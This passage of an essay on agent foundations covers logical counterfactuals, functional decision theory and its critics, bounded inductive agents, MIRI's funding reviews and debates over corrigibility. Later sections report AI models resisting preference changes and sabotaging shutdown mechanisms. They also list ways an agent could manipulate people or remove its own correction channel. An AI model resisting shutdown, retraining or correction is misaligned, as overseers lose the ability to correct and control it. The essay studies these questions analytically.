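How strong a theory the agent needs depends on the problem. Suppose a bridge collapses only if PA is inconsistent. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −10 if it collapses, while staying is worth 0. PA is consistent, so the agent should cross. But if PA proved that crossing leads to 10, the agent would cross, PA could prove that it crosses, and PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So an agent that uses PA stays. An agent that also assumes that PA is consistent crosses, but it would fail at a bridge that collapses only if its own stronger theory is inconsistent, so no agent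 of this kind does best on every such problem.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome is a function of the agent's action. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who describes a decision problem from outside has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, leaving a hole where other agents could fit, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world, like their robot Emmy, has to find that division for itself.

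### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) bases rational choice on logical counterfactuals. Its agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results. When it imagines a different output, it also imagines the corresponding change in everything else that depends on that procedure, including copies of the agent and accurate predictions of it.

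They use two familiar problems to motivate the theory. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Judged by how good the news of each act would be, as in evidential decision theory, the options are worth

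opaque box only: 0.99 · 1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory counts only what an act would cause. The boxes are already full or empty, so taking both always brings an extra $1,000. In the other problem, a lesion makes people like smoking and also usually gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The theories recommend the following:

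| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | One box | Don't smoke |
| Causal decision theory | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Functional decision theory | One box | Smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares think the last row is right, because agents who choose this way get the most of what they want. Their agent picks the action a that maximizes

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

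V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's beliefs, and x is what it has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of its decision procedure, and "do" means setting that output to a and updating whatever depends on it according to the graph G. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that worked out the consequences of supposing any logical statement true, but they admit it isn't clear how to define one, so they require someone to supply the graph.

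Yudkowsky and Soares had verdicts on Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem before they had a theory that could derive them. In Newcomb's problem, their graph has an arrow from the decision procedure to the prediction, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking problem, it has no arrow from the procedure to the lesion, so the agent smokes. They justify the difference intuitively, because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion doesn't. But they have no method for deriving the arrows, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

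They consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas the agent may have to suppose something it can already prove false.

### Which things would change?

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published criticisms from his referee's report on the paper. He says he knows of no good model of supposing an impossible proposition. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept that whatever follows from the false assumption would be the case, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if the procedure in fact takes one box, supposing that it takes two implies that the opaque box is both empty and full. The spurious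 proof about the $10 is an example of this problem.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would still be probabilities after such a supposition. The agent would presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. It also isn't clear how much else the agent should change. If it supposes that its procedure gives a different answer to one problem, it has to decide whether the answers to other problems stay the same.

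He suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is false but not impossible. This seems to work when a predictor has examined the agent, since a different agent would have led to a different prediction. It is less clear why supposing this would change the choice of a distant copy. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using another decision procedure. They rejected it because the agent would still need to imagine every predictor treating the agent's actual procedure as if it behaved like the imagined one.

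In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Will MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note". Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor goes only by nationality. She is right more often than chance, but she isn't running anything like the agent's procedure, so it is unclear whether her prediction depends on the agent's decision in the sense the theory requires. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders could accept taking both boxes in such cases. MacAskill thinks this would remove much of the theory's original motivation, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction.

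MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical system runs. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omit it wherever an ordinary one shows it. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, and the same function if it has the opposite meaning on the foreign one, but nothing in the machines themselves determines which meaning is right.

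His best-known case, Bomb, concerns functional decision theory's verdicts. An agent can take a left-hand box, which contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, or pay $100 for an empty right-hand box. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ predictions put the bomb in the left-hand box because she expected the agent to go right. The theory recommends going left, because an agent that does so almost never finds a bomb. MacAskill thinks no acceptable theory can recommend an option that is certainly worse.

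In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski replies that functional decision theory was partly meant as a vague umbrella term, and that updateless decision theory is the clearer version. It maximizes expected utility according to the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before observing anything. By that standard, a policy of going left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while going right costs $100. Going left is therefore better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski thinks anyone who poses such a problem should also specify how agents come to face it, and then judge the agents' policies over all the ways the situation could have turned out.

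MacAskill objects that an agent that acts on its prior would choose an avocado sandwich if it had expected to prefer avocado, even after discovering that it prefers hummus. Demski answers that the best policy according to the prior is to eat whichever sandwich turns out to taste better, so the agent does use what it learns. This answers the sandwich objection, but people who think that an agent that sees the bomb should avoid it will still disagree.

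Demski responds to the missing definition by saying that rival theories have the same problem, since an evidential decision theorist that is a computer program may also prove too much about its own actions. He is right, so the missing definition is a poor reason to prefer evidential decision theory for such agents, but his response doesn't supply the definition. Demski grants that his clear standard covers only single-player games without logical uncertainty, while the 2017 paper concentrated on logical cases.

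### Impossible worlds in recent logic

Philosophers have a separate literature on conditionals with impossible antecedents. On the standard account of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, all such conditionals are true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives two examples. Most people accept that if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised, but they reject the claim that if he had done so, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

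Huang and Wen divide worlds into three layers. The first contains possible worlds, the second contains impossible worlds that still obey classical logic, such as those where gold has atomic number 50, and the third contains worlds where classical logic fails. A selection function picks the relevant worlds for each "if" part, and the conditional is true if the "then" part holds in all of them. They prove that their axioms yield all the valid inferences and no others, and that a computer can always decide whether an inference is valid.

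The system gives an agent a consistent language for logical counterfactuals but doesn't determine which ones are true. If the axioms of arithmetic still hold, a false statement about a program's output can be true only in the third layer, where the model assigns truth values to sentences one by one. Which counterfactuals are true then depends on the selection function, which someone has to supply, like the graph in functional decision theory. The self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025 avoid this problem because they treat their own actions as evidence and never suppose that a program gives an impossible output.

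### Testing promises instead

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops counterfactuals. Its agent faces an endless series of choices and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. The theory doesn't define what reward any other option would have given.

They give an example in which such a definition leads to a contradiction. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values and took the better one would contradict itself, because whichever option it took, the other would be worth more.

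In each round t, the agent makes a choice and estimates its reward as eₜ. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward hₜ. A bounded rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions, where rₜ is the reward it actually receives:

- It doesn't overestimate: in the limit, the average of eₜ − rₜ is at most 0.
- It rejects hypotheses only for a reason: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the sum of rₜ − hₜ over those tests must fall without limit.

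An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance. The method resembles the market in logical induction, which partly inspired it.

In the case with the two options, one hypothesis is "take the first option and get 1/2". Following it always yields 1/2, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must then be at least 1/2 in almost every round. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must earn 1/2 on average, which requires taking the first option nearly always. The same argument works for a repeated choice between $5 and $10. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" is always correct, so the agent learns to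 take the $10, whatever it can prove about its own behaviour.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes players can settle into. Two such agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of joint play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Critch's payoffs, a player can guarantee itself only 1, while mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the two can learn to cooperate almost always. Neither player's long-run average payoff can fall below what it could guarantee itself.

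In the proof, each agent tests tempting hypotheses only in rounds when the other player punishes it. The agent therefore gets 1 whenever it tests "defect and get 3", and the hypothesis loses credibility. Learning can happen this way but doesn't have to, and it has something in common with the spurious proof. The agent avoids defecting because of what happened in unrepresentative rounds, and never finds out what it would get by defecting in an ordinary one.

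The theory rejects several intuitions about rational choice, including the idea that a rational agent should have little regret, meaning that its reward shouldn't be much smaller than its other options would have given. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, and the second always gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 3/4 but would have got 1 from the second, so its regret is 1/4. Always taking the second option leaves no regret but gives only 1/4. Oesterheld and colleagues reasonably prefer the first agent because its reward is larger.

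Their agent also tries to maximize the reward of the current round without considering the effect on later rounds. And the criterion doesn't constrain any single decision, because an agent that takes the $5 in each of the first million rounds can still satisfy it.

### What the missing definition shows

Nobody has managed to define logical counterfactuals, but that doesn't show that there is nothing to define. People take the $10 without difficulty. If you asked them what would have happened if they had taken the $5, they might say something odd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but they still recognize the $5 as the worse choice. Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that no counterfactuals are correct and that agents simply invent them, but point out that someone would still have to explain what intelligent agents do when they make decisions. Mathematicians also used effective methods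 long before Turing defined them. And no one has proved that logical counterfactuals can't be defined, whereas Sawin and Demski did prove that one combination of desired properties for logical uncertainty is impossible.

The failure limits what we can conclude from the notion. Supporters of functional decision theory agree about exact copies, where their intuitions are strong, but they have no way to settle the case of the predictor who bases its predictions on nationality, so the theory makes no definite recommendation there. Its successes in the clear cases are weak evidence for it, because the people who drew the graphs already knew which answers they wanted.

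The modal theorem assumes that the outcome is a function of the action, functional decision theory needs a graph, and Huang and Wen's logic needs a selection function. In each case, someone outside the problem has to specify how the outcome depends on the action, which the agent was supposed to work out. Bounded rational inductive agents can do without this because they face similar choices repeatedly. An agent deciding once whether to hand over control to a successor has no repeated trials to learn from.

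## Was the difficulty in the explanation, the concepts or the framework?

Researchers in agent foundations may have struggled to formalize their arguments because they explained sound ideas badly, because the ideas were confused, or because they chose the wrong mathematics. Each view has supporters. The most direct evidence is about how well the researchers explained their ideas, because in 2016 a funder asked outside experts to read several of MIRI's papers and recorded their opinions.

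### What the reviewers understood

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI submitted five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason about itself. The reviewers were four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Overall, they found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It gave MIRI $500,000, partly in recognition of its early work on the alignment problem.

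Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied to the published reviews of three of the papers. Some reviewers had missed the point. One asked why a paper on predicting the results of long computations hadn't used a standard method that averages several forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares answered that the paper contains an example with fair coins in which this method becomes far too confident. Another reviewer thought MIRI was worried about agents that reason by proving theorems. Soares explained that he didn't expect advanced AI to work like that. He said he used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for handling claims like "this program outputs 7".

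Before outside reviewers rated the three papers, Soares gave them 20%, 8% and 10% chances of a "good" rating. He also expected most readers of the first paper to say that they didn't quite understand the problem. MIRI expected such a response whether or not it had made real progress. If that was correct, the low ratings are weak evidence about its progress.

But misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the disagreement. One adviser doubted that the obstacle from Löb's theorem would matter in practice, since a system that reasons with probabilities could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this, but thought he and the advisers really disagreed about how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled account of its reasoning, and about whether basic research could influence which kind of AI people build first. A clearer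 paper on Löb's theorem wouldn't have settled either question.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) describes his several attempts to write out a detailed case for it. None seemed to capture MIRI's views, and none persuaded his colleagues, so he fell back on the simple argument that people who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

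Dewey accepted that MIRI's unusual style and its position outside the universities had put some researchers off, but he didn't think this was the main reason for their lack of interest. The reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately. His best evidence is probably that academics had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, including corrigibility, which MIRI had also explained. But he considered MIRI's decision theory a significant advance in philosophy, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the fact that few philosophers supported it. He gave a 10% chance that this kind of research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

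Logical induction shows how much a good write-up can help. It was one of the five results in 2016, but MIRI had presented it only in person. The following year, a highly regarded machine learning researcher reviewed the work very favourably. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although it remained sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions.

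Logical induction was also a much better result than the earlier ones. One of the 2016 papers gave a method that respects logical relations between sentences, and another gave a method that learns statistical patterns. Soares found neither paper compelling on its own, but it was interesting that the two simple methods didn't fit together. The attempt to combine their advantages led to logical induction, and better writing could not have replaced that work.

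None of the reviewed papers was about corrigibility. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces an account by MIRI's writers from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that grantmakers and journal editors had trouble seeing what the shutdown problem was. Many saw a simple mathematical puzzle and concluded that MIRI expected AI itself to be simple and mathematical. But MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody had a really good idea. Poor communication may have kept people from working on corrigibility, but it doesn't explain why those who worked on it had so much trouble.

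### Is there a compact theory to find?

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, places the field somewhere between mathematics and science. He wants to understand something in the real world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he doesn't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. He sees no use for experiments in his own work because, he argues, people already have plenty of experience of agents but don't understand what they know. He compares this with the theory of computation, which Turing developed without running experiments.

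In a reply longer than the essay, an anonymous critic objects that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat definition. People remember the elegant theories that later proved useful and forget the far larger number that didn't. Someone who never tests a theory can keep proving theorems about it without finding out that it describes the wrong thing. The critic also points out that theories can already be tested on imperfect agents, namely people and language models.

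Altair answers that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he only meant he has no reason to run code yet, because after more than three years he still doesn't have a theory that makes strong claims. That is reasonable early in a project, but it means the comparison with Turing is still only a hope. Altair also suggests that Turing was trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, while commenters replied that he was trying to answer Hilbert's question about a mechanical procedure for logic. This weakens the comparison, because Hilbert's question gave Turing's definition an exact problem to solve, and few questions about agents are as exact.

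In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized what he called "realism about rationality", roughly the belief that rationality and intelligence can be described by a simple theory, like those in physics. Altair's critic quotes an exchange between Ngo and a reader about two imaginary groups of astronomers. One group is sure that planets follow a simple rule and guesses that they move in circles. The other expects exceptions everywhere and never looks for a rule. The circles are wrong, but the reader thinks the people who eventually find the true orbits will be the intellectual descendants of the first group. Ngo replied that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalize. If the two groups were studying what makes people happy or start-ups succeed, the second could learn a lot by experiment while the first wrote elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

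In the discussion of *Agent foundations*, Ngo says that he now holds something very close to the view he used to criticize. The dispute continued in 2026 in the comments on his history of AI alignment, *What just happened*. One commenter thinks intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin and mathematical reasoning before Turing, because a subject that nobody understands always looks messy. This is a good answer to anyone who is certain that no theory exists, but the examples are all successes, so they can't show how often such a search succeeds. Another commenter, whose work contributed the main result on cooperation between programs like FairBot, sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems now under development. He describes agent foundations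 as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

The evidence for treating agency as a single subject, as these arguments do, varies by concept. Most of the properties that researchers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty follow from one criterion, as one would expect if they described a single thing. Thornley, Harms and Turner defined different properties for corrigibility, which suggests that it is several things, though there may be a connection that nobody has found yet.

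### What the failures of corrigibility show

MIRI's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* draws a stronger conclusion from the failures. It argues that if there were a natural way to build an AI system that lets people correct its mistakes, one might hope to find a simple version in toy models. Researchers instead ran into difficulties everywhere, it says, and the complications of the real world won't make the problem easier.

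They also regret having presented the problem as a choice between working and shutting down. They were looking for an agent that could take one more yes-or-no answer from people and include it in its preferences. Such an agent could go wrong in three ways:

- It could remove the part of itself that listens to people.
- It could manipulate people into giving an answer that is easy to satisfy.
- It could work out in advance what people would eventually tell it, act on that, and ignore them when they say they have made a mistake.

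MIRI's writers call corrigibility "anti-natural" for capable agents. They argue that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that a system able to do this will use the same kind of thinking to get around its programmers' safeguards. They expect that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will damage at least one of the two properties.

It is hard to say how much the failures support this. MIRI's writers admit that researchers have put far less effort into corrigibility than into string theory, for example. With so little work, researchers would probably have failed even if the problem were only moderately hard. The last failed proposal that MIRI's writers describe in detail has the same flaw as the 2015 correction term, and later researchers repaired it with a counterfactual correction.

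Koen Holtman, whose car-factory agent uses such a correction, has said that the 2015 paper created a myth that corrigibility is difficult. His results support him on the agent's incentives towards the button, but less on corrigibility as a whole, because of the trouble with subagents and the lobbying he discovered later.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, blames the framework. In the discussion of MIRI's account, he argues that corrigibility becomes hard to think about, or impossible, in a toy model that assumes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and strictly separates beliefs from goals. He thinks the axioms describe people, states, companies and language models poorly. An agent in such a model learns new facts but never changes what it wants, whereas people seem to change both their beliefs and their goals. Animals don't behave like expected utility maximizers either, even though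 evolution has had a very long time to improve them. Kulveit thinks this is partly because computation takes resources, and he would rather start from a theory that accounts for them. He adds that the standard framework deals badly with agents made up of smaller agents and with preferences about an agent's own thinking. The latter seems especially relevant because a corrigible agent is supposed to care about how its goals change.

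A defender of the axioms replied that they were still the best available for modelling rational agents, and that rejecting their conclusions would be like rejecting Newton's predictions because his theory of gravity has gaps. Another commenter pointed out that physicists know when Newton's theory applies, while nobody has a comparable rule for when an intelligent agent will act like a utility maximizer. Kulveit tentatively preferred a comparison with the classical theory of radiation, which worked in some cases but also predicted that a hot object would give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Physicists were right to distrust that prediction before they had a better theory.

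One way to test Kulveit's diagnosis is to change the framework and see which difficulties disappear. The agent's incentive to press or protect its button can be solved for ordinary expected utility maximizers, so the framework did not cause that difficulty. By giving up completeness, Thornley no longer had to balance utilities exactly, which is an improvement, but his agents still manage the news. The conflict over obedient successors affects every kind of agent. The framework therefore explains only some of the difficulty. This test is incomplete because Thornley gave up only one axiom, and Kulveit would also change how the theory treats computation and goals.

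### Can testing replace theory?

Designers may not need an exact definition of corrigibility. Getting it roughly right is enough if the right interpretation of what people want lies in what some call a basin of attraction. In a passage that Dewey quotes, Paul Christiano pictures this basin as a huge crater of good-enough interpretations in a landscape of possible ones. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask people what to do and won't manipulate them, so they can correct its remaining errors until it reaches the centre.

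Dewey found this plausible. He thought training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of was more promising than deriving good reasoning from axioms, because training could also teach the rules of thumb people use when they aren't sure which theory is correct. If the lack of a theory turned out to be dangerous, he expected some informative failures to occur in weaker systems first, but he acknowledged that other failures would appear only once a system was very capable.

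MIRI's writers concentrate on those later failures. They compare testing an AI system to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to learn whether he would be a good dictator of the country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up or refuse him the job, so his behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Likewise, people can safely test an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower them. Predicting what it will do later requires a theory of how its thinking will change as it becomes more powerful, and no safe experiment can test that theory on a system that could overpower people.

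They also think that training a system to be corrigible requires a definition of corrigibility. Someone who has seen that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16, but has no general idea of addition, will struggle to choose good training examples or to check that a system has learned to add. Similarly, a system might learn something that looks like corrigibility in training but differs from it later, and without a definition its designers wouldn't know what to look for.

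The argument about Bob shows that successful tests aren't enough, but not that the missing theory has to be a general theory of agents. A good theory of how neural networks generalize from their training might be more useful, and researchers could develop it largely by experiment. The basin of attraction is no better established, since Christiano's crater is an intuition about what nearly correct systems would do, and even Harms has become less optimistic about it.

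Experiments on language models haven't settled the dispute. MIRI's writers cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, resisted changes to its preferences, and they say that people who understood the problem had expected this since the 2000s. A critic in the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* replies that some models of similar ability didn't behave this way in a follow-up study. If so, the behaviour depends on more than a model's capability.

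In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda investigated and concluded, in the critic's summary, that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. A Palisade employee disagreed. Some models interfered with shutdown even after many explicit instructions about which command took priority. The behaviour also became more common when the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the developer's, and giving the models harder problems made almost no difference. Confusion may still be part of the explanation, but it doesn't obviously predict these results.

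Another commenter thinks such tests reveal very little about a model's real dispositions either way, because the best models can often tell when a scenario is artificial and may only be playing a role in a fake shutdown. For the same reason, training that stops the behaviour in a test might not change what the model does in a real situation.

The critic mainly objects to how pessimists treat evidence. When a model resists correction, they say their theory predicted it. When the resistance has another explanation, they say the theory was only about superintelligence. The critic asks, for example, whether anyone expects Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to understand its own situation fairly well, to hack into Anthropic to avoid being replaced. A defender answers that a sensible model wouldn't try, because it would fail. That is a valid point, but it makes good behaviour from today's models hardly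 any evidence against the theory. Their bad behaviour in artificial tests then can't be strong evidence for the theory unless its supporters say in advance which results would count against it. The experiments do show that current models sometimes resist shutdown or retraining, which many people find surprising, but they don't yet show whether the models do so to protect their goals.

### What a proof checker can and can't settle

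Some proofs in agent foundations have contained errors, and AI systems and proof checkers have begun to make such errors easier to find. In 2016, one of the reviewers found that a proof about delayed observations treated random quantities as if they were fixed. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called that result incorrect, but he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications. Ten years later, an OpenAI model found the gap in Critch's proof of the bounded Löb theorem, and Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to prove a version of the theorem.

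A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match what their author meant. Many of the worst mistakes about corrigibility were mismatches of this sort. Theorem 4 of the 2015 shutdown paper is correct, but it doesn't rule out the arm that presses the button. A checker would also have accepted a proof that Harms's formula favours the perverse servant, who usually burns the dinner.

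Writing an idea out for a machine can still expose problems with the idea. The paper that most impressed the 2016 reviewers, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, implemented a form of self-trust in HOL, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Soares says one reason for doing this is to test the idea. But one reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried the method on a self-modifying program, which was the case that motivated it. The code showed that the method worked as stated, but not whether it was what such a program would need.

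Proofs that take less effort to produce could help more with definitions if researchers used them to look for unwelcome consequences of those definitions. A researcher could propose a definition of corrigibility and ask an AI system for the strangest agent that satisfies it. Such a search might have found the perverse servant long before Harms did. Somebody would still need the informal idea of corrigibility to recognize that a servant who burns the dinner isn't corrigible.

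Making proofs easier to produce could also lead to many correct theorems about the wrong objects, which Altair's critic fears already happens. In remarks that Soares included with his reply, Yudkowsky said that when MIRI's solution to a problem needed difficult mathematics, its researchers were probably still "flailing around". He expected that the ideas that eventually proved useful would be simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that most readers would think they could have come up with them.
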